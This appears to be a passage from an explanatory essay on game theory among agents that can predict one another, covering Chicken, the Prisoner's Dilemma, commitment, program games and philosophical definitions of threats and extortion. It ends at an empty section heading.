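# Extortion and coordination among agents that can predict one another

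## Games, equilibria and commitments

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. It covers price wars, arms races, wage talks and two cars meeting on a road wide enough for one. The participants are called players or agents, and can be people, firms, governments or computer programs.

In the simplest games, each player has to guess what the others will do. Agents that can predict one another face less guesswork, which can hurt or help them. A threatener, meaning an agent that declares it will do harm unless it gets its way, has most to gain from a target it expects to give in, so being predictable can make an agent a victim. It can also make an agent a good partner, because others can count on it to keep its side of a deal. Extortion and cooperation both depend on what each side expects of the other, as three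 small games show.

### Three games

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

**The Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the row player's best response (the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does) in both cases. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for the column player. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

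Mutual defection is this game's only Nash equilibrium. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an "announcement test" in which all the players announce their strategies at once, and the strategies are an equilibrium if nobody wants to reconsider. In this game, both players would want to reconsider after announcing cooperation, but neither would after announcing defection.

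A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, but going from mutual cooperation to the cell where the row player gets 5 is not, because the column player drops from 3 to 0. Mutual defection is the only one of the four cells that allows a Pareto improvement, and it is also the cell the players reach when each plays a best response.

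Real people don't always play the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the game at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. In that experiment and many since, players have often cooperated to some degree. Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is worth computing, because it shows why this kind of cooperation is hard to sustain.

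The trouble can arise even when the agents have little conflict of interest. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number. If they tie, they split the bonus. At 7 and 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then has the same reason to go to 5. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, worth 2 to each, even though both agents care mostly about quality.

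**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. A driver does best to go straight if the other swerves (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to swerve if the other goes straight (1 rather than 0). *Elements of Game Theory* (Georgiou, 2015) gives a mechanical way to find the equilibria, which is to mark the row player's best payoff in each column and the column player's best payoff in each row. Any cell with both marks is an equilibrium. Chicken has two such cells, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves.

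A third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means the players randomise. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving yields an expected payoff of 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, and going straight yields 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p. These are equal when p = 1/2. If both drivers go straight half the time, neither can do better by changing, and each expects a payoff of 2. They crash in one game out of four. Both would do better if they always swerved, but that fails the announcement test.

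Making crashes less harmful does not make this equilibrium any better for the players. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyzes a closely related game in which two people can each claim an asset worth V, and both lose c if both claim. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims with probability V/(V + c). When V = 99 and c = 1, they fight about 98% of the time, which wipes out the asset's whole value and leaves each with an expected payoff of exactly zero.

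**The stag hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It takes two hunters to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4 times the probability that the other hunts stag too, so it is the better choice only if that probability is above 3/4. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. At exactly 3/4 a hunter is indifferent, so there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with that probability and has an expected payoff of 3. The stag equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on the hare equilibrium, but a hunter who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will hunt hare is right to hunt hare too.

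Myerson disagrees with economists who have suggested that theory should never predict an equilibrium when another one is better for everybody. He imagines two islands whose people play a stag hunt every day. On the rich island everyone expects the good equilibrium, and on the poor island everyone expects the bad one. Someone on the poor island who acts as if he were on the rich one only makes himself poorer. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told the podcaster Daniel Filan that even agents that are very good at responding to their surroundings can end up in a bad equilibrium, because each is responding correctly to the others.

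Nash's paper proves that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. It also shows that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that payoffs can differ between equilibria in other games. In Chicken and the stag hunt, a player therefore needs a further reason to expect one equilibrium over another, such as a custom or some other focal point.

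### Why an empty threat fails

A game tree shows the order of moves, which a matrix does not. It has a fork for each decision and payoffs at the tips. The standard way to solve a game tree is backward induction, which *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines as finding the best choice at each of the last forks, taking those choices as given, and working back towards the start.

In a variant of Chicken, Ann chooses first and Ben sees her choice before he makes his own. If Ann has swerved, Ben goes straight. If she has gone straight, Ben swerves, because swerving gets him 1 and crashing gets him 0. Ann can work this out in advance, so she goes straight and gets 4, while Ben gets 1.

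Before Ann moves, Ben might threaten to go straight whatever she does. If she believed him, she would swerve and he would get 4. But if she goes straight anyway, carrying out the threat would give him 0, while swerving would give him 1. Since nothing binds him to the threat, he would swerve. Ann knows this, so she ignores the threat.

An empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann swerves and Ben plans to go straight whatever she does. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because Ann never tests Ben's plan. Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 economics Nobel with Nash, worked on refining Nash's definition to exclude superfluous equilibria. A threat is credible if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came.

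Promises have the same weakness. Suppose Ann moves before Ben in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ben promises to cooperate if she does. Once she has cooperated, he gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Ann expects him to break his promise, so she defects.

A later game can sometimes supply the missing incentive. In Myerson's example, two players play a Prisoner's Dilemma and then a stag hunt, and both expect to play the good equilibrium of the stag hunt only if both cooperated in the first game. The reward and the punishment are both credible because each is an equilibrium, so neither player gains by deviating alone. With his payoffs, a player who defects gains 20 in the first game and loses 30 in the second. With the payoffs used here, a defector gains 2 and loses only 1 in the stag hunt, so it would take three stag hunts in a row to deter defection.

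### Why it can pay to give up options

Ben's other remedy is to make sure that he cannot swerve. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later actions, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of its uses in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.

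Schelling's paradox is that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver realises this, she has to yield. In the matrix, this commitment removes Ben's option to swerve and leaves Ann to choose between 1 and 0, so Ben gets 4 instead of 1. Borrowing a phrase from accident law, Schelling says the committed party leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

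He gives a purer case in which nobody risks a crash. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him. The buyer no longer has to bluff when he says he won't pay more, and a seller who understands this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

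The bet works only if the seller sees it, the buyer cannot revoke it, and the buyer makes it before the seller commits himself. Schelling points out that the bet may not be irrevocable, since the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000 when the buyer makes the bet, there is no sale.

Commitment also makes a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Schelling distinguishes two things that people call threats. A firm that warns it will match a rival's price cut may just be describing its own incentives. Somebody who threatens to ram a car that won't give way doesn't want to do it, either before or after the other driver refuses. But he may well want to bind himself to do it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The other driver becomes less likely to refuse as it becomes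 more certain that the threat would be carried out.

Players can also give up options to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld give disarmament as a reason for a player to shrink its own set of choices, even though having more choices generally does no harm. Each side verifiably gives up a little because doing so induces the other to take the next step. Whether the sides are giving up warheads or lines of code, the hard part is arranging the steps so that neither gains by stopping halfway.

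### Choosing a policy that others can see

If Ben waits until Ann's car is already coming at him, he chooses an action and can't change her move. If he binds himself beforehand, he instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may meet, including how it responds to other agents' policies. If Ann can see Ben's policy, her move depends on it. Ben has four simple policies in the version of Chicken where Ann moves first (her payoff is again the first number).

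| Ben's policy | If Ann swerves | If Ann goes straight | Ann's best reply | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | Straight | 1 |
| Always go straight | 1, 4 | 0, 0 | Swerve | 4 |
| Copy Ann | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | Swerve | 3 |
| Do the opposite of Ann | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | Straight | 1 |

Under backward induction, Ben does the opposite of what Ann does. This is his best action at every fork, but as a visible policy it ties for worst. Ann exploits it because she can rely on Ben to be sensible. If Ben instead commits to copying Ann, they get 3 each. This is a conditional commitment, one that depends on what the other player does, and it works only because Ben is ready to crash.

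Copying also produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ann can see that Ben is bound to do whatever she does, she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates. But the same power to commit also lets Ben take nearly all of the gain. Suppose he commits to defect if she defects, and to cooperate with probability slightly above one third if she cooperates. Ann still cooperates, because she expects slightly more than 1 from cooperating and exactly 1 from defecting, and Ben expects about 4.3.

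This assumes that others can see the policy and that it is binding. Among people, both are usually true only to a degree. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that organisations are partly transparent, since outsiders can read the rules of the US Congress and ask its members what they think. Software could meet both conditions more fully, because its designers can fix its goals and alter its code. In a program game, each player's policy is the program it submits, which the other players' programs can read.

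Conitzer and Oesterheld's survey covers four ways one agent might predict another. It can observe how the other has played and expect it to keep playing that way. It can simulate the other by running the other's program. It can prove facts about the other's code, for instance that the program will cooperate. Or it can notice that the other is very similar to itself, perhaps a copy of the same software, and conclude that the two will probably choose the same way.

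## Setting out who predicts whom and who commits first

The payoffs in Chicken don't determine who wins. Ben gets 4 if he can bind himself to go straight before Ann chooses, and 1 if he has to respond sensibly to her choice. So an analyst also needs to know the order in which the agents commit and who can predict whom.

### Four versions of Chicken

In the first version, the drivers choose at the same moment, neither can predict the other, and each expects 2 in the mixed equilibrium.

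If Ben visibly commits to going straight, Ann swerves. Economists call Ben the leader, Ann the follower, and a game with these roles a Stackelberg game.

In the third version nobody commits, but Ann can predict Ben's move perfectly. If Ben doesn't know this and goes straight half the time, Ann always does the opposite. They never crash and average 2.5 each, so her foresight helps them both. But if Ben finds out, he can go straight every time, because she will foresee it and swerve. He gets 4 and she gets 1, which is less than she expected when she couldn't predict his move. If her predictions are right only with probability a and she acts on them, Ben expects 4a from going straight and 3 − 2a from swerving, so going straight is still better whenever a is above one half.

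| Version of Chicken | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, no prediction (mixed equilibrium) | 2 | 2 |
| Ben visibly commits first | 1 | 4 |
| Ann predicts Ben, and he doesn't know it | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ann predicts Ben, and he knows it | 1 | 4 |
| Each predicts the other and plays a best response | 4 or 1 | 1 or 4 |

Ann becomes the follower because her move depends on Ben's and his doesn't depend on hers, regardless of who acts first. Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience: in some games, a player who can foresee everything does worse if the opponent knows it. There are 78 different two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. According to *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, only six of them, including Chicken, are games where neither player has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other does) and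 the omniscient player's opponent gets its favourite outcome at the omniscient player's expense. Brams thought the paradox could be resolved, but *Game theory and omniscience* argues that it can't be in normal games.

In the fourth version, each driver predicts the other perfectly and plays a best response. Two outcomes are consistent with this, and in each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Mutual prediction rules out the crash, but it doesn't determine which driver gets the 4.

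An agent that never adapts can therefore beat a cleverer one. A commenter on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that if you play Chicken with God, God loses, because he sees that you won't swerve. This strategy works only if enough other drivers adapt. Suppose a share q of drivers always go straight, and the rest swerve for them but play the mixed equilibrium among themselves. Always going straight yields 4(1 − q) on average and adapting yields q + 2(1 − q), so going straight does better only while fewer than two thirds of drivers do it.

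### When more reasoning power lowers the payoff

The same thing can happen when one agent has more computing power. The standard example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

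In the variant called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation, so it learns before choosing whether the closed box is full. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in either case, so it takes both. The predictor can work out that the agent will do this, and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that couldn't finish the simulation and took one box would have got $1,000,000.

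The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes this precise, drawing on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. It uses two systems of axioms, Peano arithmetic for whole numbers and ZFC for set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. For each payoff, from $1,001,000 down to $0, the agent looks for a proof that some action leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds one.

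First suppose the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent can search only proofs up to a certain length in ZFC. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and no proof that any action yields more, so it takes one box and gets the money.

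If the two search methods are swapped, the agent can trace the predictor's limited search to its end, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case, so the predictor proves that it will and leaves the box empty.

The losing agent has more computing power but weaker axioms. A comment on the post points out that the agent can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may be right not to trust the prediction. The example shows that extra computing power can hurt an agent that distrusts the prediction, which is a narrower result than the informal story suggests.

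Extra information needn't hurt an agent that chooses its policy in advance, an approach that Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call policy selection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Such an agent can choose a policy that uses everything it sees or one that ignores some of it. An agent that always responds to its latest observation can't choose to ignore what it sees.

### Cutting off the regress

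Suppose Ann predicts Ben by running a copy of his program, and his program predicts Ann by running a copy of hers. Each copy starts another copy, so the predictions never finish.

In the 1960s, Nigel Howard proposed building the predictions in levels. A player picks an ordinary strategy at the lowest level and, at each higher level, a rule for responding to the other players' rules one level down. The hierarchy has no top, and Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, judge that it hasn't proved useful in applications. Program games avoid the levels because each player submits one program. A fixed order of commitment also ends the regress, because the last agent to commit can read the earlier commitments and respond to them.

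Even with full access to each other's code, two agents can't always predict each other. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, illustrates this with *ampeh*, a game that girls play in Ghana. Two players jump and each lands on one foot. One tries to match the other's foot, and the other tries to avoid a match. Two robots that could read each other's programs couldn't both predict in time, because the one trying to match would then always succeed, and so would the other. At least one of them must be too slow. Chicken has the same problem if Ann's policy is to copy Ben and Ben's is to do the opposite of Ann, since no pair of moves satisfies both policies.

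Randomising can make an agent unpredictable, but Gibbard notes that a calculation that looks random isn't enough if the other side can do it too. The agent needs true randomness or a calculation it can keep hidden.

### Have rational players already foreseen each other?

Game theorists often end the regress by assuming that there is one correct theory of rational play and that both players know it. Each player will then have foreseen the other's conclusion by the time the other reaches it. Gibbard calls this the Mutual Predictability Assumption and defends it against the philosopher Edward McClennen.

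According to Gibbard, McClennen argued that the assumption leads to absurd advice. If Ben foresees whatever Ann concludes, she should judge each move by how she would do if Ben played his best response to it, as if she were moving first. Ben can reason the same way, so both go straight and crash. McClennen concluded that the assumption must be wrong.

Gibbard agrees that the advice is absurd but denies that it follows. He separates two claims that Ann could make:

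- "If I am going to go straight, then Ben expects me to." She can accept this, because she thinks they both know what is rational and that she will do it.
- "If I were to go straight, Ben would have expected it." She can't accept this until she knows that going straight is the rational choice. If it isn't, Ben expects her to swerve, and going straight would take him by surprise.

He compares this to doing a sum. Someone who is good at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Before adding the numbers, the winner can rightly think that if he is going to conclude the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be silly to mark $130 for that reason, because the total is $125 and he would get nothing.

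The two claims lead to different tests of a strategy. Under the standard test, a strategy passes if no alternative would do better against the other player's best response to it. Going straight passes because Ben's best response is to swerve, and Ann then gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving. Swerving also passes because Ben's best response is to go straight, and Ann then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight and crashing. The absurd test compares strategies by how well each does against the best response to it. Going straight scores 4 and swerving scores 1, so under this test both drivers should go straight.

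Gibbard's reply works when prediction rests on a shared theory of rationality. It is weaker when Ben reads Ann's program, because his prediction would change if her program did. Ann is then entitled to the second claim, and going straight makes sense if Ben simply responds to what he reads. But if she is also reading his program and responding to it, they can't both be the leader.

Gibbard also questions whether a theory of rationality has to pick a single choice. If it allows several, Ben may know the theory and know that Ann is rational without knowing what she will do. Chicken seems a good candidate for a game where this happens, since both moves pass the standard test.

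### Players who might be found out

Halpern and Pass call players translucent if they might reveal what they are going to do, which places them between total opacity and perfect prediction. In their example, two firms are deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a firm a small reward r, and being sued costs it a larger penalty p. If neither sues, both get 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so standard game theory predicts that both firms will sue.

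But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing is worth r − pε on average, so the firm holds back if pε is greater than r. With a reward r of 1 and a penalty p of 100, a leak probability just above 1% is enough to deter it. *Translucent Players* (2016) applies the same idea to cooperation in social dilemmas. Each player believes that, with some probability, the other would detect a change of strategy and change its own in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate would cooperate only if it thought detection more likely than not.

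Ordinarily, a player should choose its best response to what it expects the others to do. For translucent players, Halpern and Pass let those expectations depend on the player's own choice, so they can rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. They call such a strategy minimax dominated. Removing one strategy can make another minimax dominated. In one of their games, two players each name a whole number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, while any other number yields at least 1.5, so 1 is eliminated. Naming 2 then yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5, so 2 is eliminated as well. This continues until only k is left.

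In Chicken, neither move is minimax dominated, since swerving yields between 1 and 3 and going straight yields between 0 and 4. If the players also know each other's actual strategies, the theory rules out only the crash, because either driver could have guaranteed herself 1 by swerving. Both drivers can rationally swerve if each believes that the other would detect a switch to going straight and go straight too. Translucency therefore makes the good outcome possible, but whether it happens depends on the drivers' beliefs about reactions they may never observe.

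Halpern and Pass also ask how far players must keep believing that the others are rational. In the stricter version of their theory, Ann believes that Ben would be rational even if she deviated, so she can't expect him to punish her with a move that would be irrational whatever he believed. Program games have no such limit, since a program can punish a deviation however much that lowers its owner's payoff.

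### Games that commitments leave unchanged

If agents can make irrevocable commitments that respond to other commitments, the order in which they commit may matter, depending on the game. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study such commitments, which they call absolute. Their main example is programs that run automatically on a blockchain.

A game is called Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make binding commitments, one after another and in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. In one simple game that is not resilient, the first player has a coin, which he can keep or hand over, and the second player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, he keeps the coin because her threat is not credible. If she can commit to annihilation unless she gets the coin, he hands it over.

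A game is resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and already reach it in equilibrium. Resilience is harder to establish in other games. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, the buyer loses a deposit if he disputes a good delivery. The seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing the delivery. The buyer gives in if the item is worth more to him than the price and deposit together. The seller gains nothing, so the attack works only if she is willing to hurt the buyer when it costs her nothing. In the second scheme, an arbiter settles disputes and sometimes gets them wrong, so a false dispute could cost the seller money, and the scheme is resilient.

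A computer can efficiently check whether a two-player game is resilient if both players see all earlier moves. With an unlimited number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking is easier because a game that is resilient when some number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can.

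A third player can determine whether a threat between two others works. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach (with names added here), Ann moves first. If she goes left, Cara chooses left or right. If she goes right, Ben chooses. The table shows how each player ranks the outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Moves | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann left, Cara left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann left, Cara right | 4 | 4 | 2 |
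| Ann right, Ben left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann right, Ben right | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without commitments, Ann goes right and Ben goes left, which is the outcome Ben and Cara both like best. A commitment by only one player doesn't change this. But suppose Ann can commit first and Ben second. Ann commits to going left unless Ben commits to going right. If he refuses, Cara will go right and Ben will get his worst outcome, so he complies and Ann gets her best. Ann's threat works only because Ben can also commit, since otherwise he could not bind himself to going right.

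If Cara can commit before Ann and Ben, she can protect Ben by committing to go left if Ann makes the threat. Refusing then gets Ben his second-best outcome, which he prefers to complying. Ann would end up with her third-best outcome, so she drops the threat. If Cara can commit only after the others, she can't help. By then she would actually have to go left, and Ben knows she won't because she prefers going right.

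### Signs of a wrong description

An analyst who orders commitments by date can get the order wrong. In a problem that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a researcher obtains the original code of a wealthy trading program. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. The program can rewrite itself after he takes the code but before he decides. He uses the original code to predict how the program will use that chance. If it would bind itself to refuse, he can foresee that and has no reason to release the virus. The policy in the original code is therefore the first commitment, regardless of when the rewrite happens, though decision theories disagree about whether the program should reason this way.

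Another sign is a set of expectations that can't all come true. If Ann and Ben each describe themselves as the leader in Chicken, each expects 4, but no cell of the table gives 4 to both. Comparing their plans reveals the mistake before anyone drives. If nobody compares them, both go straight and get 0. The opposite mistake does little harm. If each driver wrongly thinks the other has committed to going straight, both swerve and get 3 where they expected 1. But agents have a reason to make the more harmful mistake in a commitment race, where each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

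## Recognising a threat and working out whether it pays

An agent has to tell threats apart from offers and warnings before it can choose a policy towards threats. If it refused every conditional demand, it would lose many good trades, because even a shopkeeper makes such a demand by keeping the goods unless the customer pays.

Tobias Baumann's essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. This is extortion, the use of a threat to obtain a transfer. The main definitions of a threat agree on this case but not on harder ones.

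### Harm that costs both sides

In game theory, a threat is a declared policy of harming the target unless it complies, where the threatener would not otherwise find the harm worth inflicting. Alice's statement is a threat because pressing the button costs her $500. If she gained from pressing it, Bob would expect her to press it anyway, and telling him so would only be a warning. To influence him, she would have to promise not to press it if he paid. According to *Credible Commitments*, the maker of a threat loses something if it fails, while the maker of a promise loses something if it succeeds.

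A robber who points a gun at someone may be making a threat or giving a warning. If he would rather not fire because neighbours would hear the shot, he is making a threat. If a living witness is more dangerous to him than the noise, he would rather shoot anyone who resists, and he is giving a warning. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that the victim is deaf. A robber who didn't want to shoot would have no reason to menace somebody who couldn't hear him, so being able to hear is a disadvantage when he is making a threat, but an advantage when he is giving a warning.

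This definition also covers a lot of ordinary bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who announces that she will refuse anything below $5 threatens to harm them both. A buyer does the same when he says he will walk away from a price he would rather pay than lose the deal.

### Harm measured against a baseline

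Most later philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who also published Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists his conditions. In simplified form, Alice coerces Bob if she wants to stop him from doing something and tells him she will make doing it less attractive, and he believes her and holds back partly for that reason. So if Bob defies the threat, Alice has not coerced him in Nozick's sense.

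Threats and offers can both meet these conditions. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The difference is whether refusing leaves a person worse off than the baseline, which is what would have happened if no demand had been made. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so refusing the robber leaves her worse off. A travel agent's proposal is an offer because a customer who doesn't pay normally gets no holiday, so she loses nothing by declining.

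*Coercive Offers* discusses the philosopher Hillel Steiner's version of this test. Let a be the value to Bob of complying, b the value of refusing, and n the value of the baseline. Steiner calls the proposal a threat if n > a > b and an offer if a > b = n. If a > n > b, it is a "throffer", which combines a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. With the button, n is 10,000, a is 9,000 and b is 0, so it is a threat. *Coercive Offers* objects that an offer can be so poor that Bob prefers to decline it, which makes b greater than a. Comparing b with n avoids this problem, because the result depends only on whether refusing leaves Bob worse off than if he had heard nothing from Alice.

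But the baseline is open to dispute. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. In another case, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses, a supplier will sell an addict his usual $20 dose only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Here the usual course of events makes the proposal a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick's rule was to use the one the recipient prefers.

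Other philosophers have tried to settle on a single baseline:

- Michael Gorr let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who fires people for not working would be threatening them.
- Alan Wertheimer compared refusal with how well off the recipient ought to be, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. For the threat to coerce, he also required that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in.
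- David Zimmerman used what the recipient would have without the proposer's interference. If an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, and also stops anyone from building boats, the baseline is the life that person could have had after leaving.

Harry Frankfurt objected to any use of the expected course of events in identifying threats. In his example, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises, a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

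A commenter on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested using what Alice would do if she thought Bob couldn't respond to incentives as a baseline, since this depends on neither custom nor morality. She would then have no reason to press the button. Another commenter replied that an agent who can't respond to incentives isn't a well-defined agent. Alice could also cheat the test if she could alter her own preferences so that she enjoyed destroying Bob's money, because her threat would then pass for an offer to hold back. Bob could answer that she altered them only because she expected him to pay, but to show this he would have to know her history as well as her present preferences.

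### Harm done on purpose

A third definition, usually credited to the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends on the motive for the harm. Alice threatens Bob if she would take an action to lower his payoff. An action she would take even if he didn't mind it isn't a threat, however much it hurts him.

In explaining coercion, some philosophers look mainly at the person making the demand. Grant Lamond's account, for instance, requires that this person intend to set back the target's interests. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts such accounts with Nozick's, which looks at how the target's situation changes.

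The ultimatum game is also a problem for this definition. A responder who refuses $4 out of $10 lowers the proposer's payoff on purpose, yet Yudkowsky doesn't regard refusing an unfair split as a threat. Excluding such refusals requires a standard of fairness, and players who have done different amounts of work, or who value money differently, may disagree about what is fair.

### Four hard cases

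The table applies these tests to a road through someone's home, a paid promise not to divorce, legal punishment, and selling food in a famine. The first two cases each have two versions.

| Case | Costly to both? | Worse than expected? | Worse than what is owed? | Done to lower the payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest route for a road runs through a house, and the builder will go round it for a fee | No | No | Yes | No |
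| The route through the house costs more, and the builder chooses it to make the owner pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A spouse who wants a divorce will stay if paid | No | No | No, if spouses may leave | No |
| A spouse who wants to stay will divorce unless paid | Yes | Yes | No, if spouses may leave | Yes |
| The state imprisons thieves to deter theft | Yes | Depends on whether the law is part of the baseline | No, if the punishment is just | Yes |
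| A merchant in a famine sells grain at a high price that others will pay | No | No | Yes, if the starving are owed food | No |

In the cheap road case, the expected baseline makes the builder's proposal an offer of a detour if the road was always going to go through the house. But if the owner has a right to keep her house, he is demanding payment for respecting that right, which is a threat under the moral baseline. Similarly, a merchant who asks the market price during a famine leaves a starving family no worse off than if he had stayed at home, but he may owe them the grain. If nobody else would buy the grain and he would rather sell it cheaply than keep it, refusing to lower the price also risks leaving him worse off, so the refusal is a threat under the textbook definition.

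Unlike the moral baseline, the textbook definition makes the divorce case depend on what the spouse wants. Commenters on the forum post thought a spouse who really wants to leave may accept money to stay, but that demanding money for being faithful is extortion, because faithfulness is already owed. In ordinary blackmail, revealing an affair is usually legal, and so is asking for money, but demanding money to keep quiet is a crime. A baseline of legal rights can't explain this, but the textbook definition can, because the blackmailer usually gains nothing by revealing the affair.

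Punishment is a hard case because most people think it is justified. A town that banishes killers is safer even if banishment deters nobody, so announcing the policy is a warning. A ruler who executes tax evaders gains only if others pay out of fear, so his policy is a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion to Baumann's essay, suggests that people accept retaliation and condemn extortion because the possibility of retaliation makes most agents better off by supporting cooperation, while the possibility of extortion makes most of them worse off. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion if a complete egoist would otherwise walk past, but the average person benefits from them.

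The moral baseline helps in deciding whom to blame, but it is less useful for predicting what a threatener will do, because he may not share the target's morals. A builder whose cheapest route runs through the house will build there if the owner refuses to pay, whatever her rights are. A builder who chose the route to extract money has no reason to choose it if he expects her to refuse. An agent choosing a policy therefore needs to know whether the other party would still do the harm if it expected no payment. It also needs to know what its policy would encourage, since blackmailers who expect payment spend their time digging up secrets and traders who expect payment stock more goods.

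### What the threat is worth to each side

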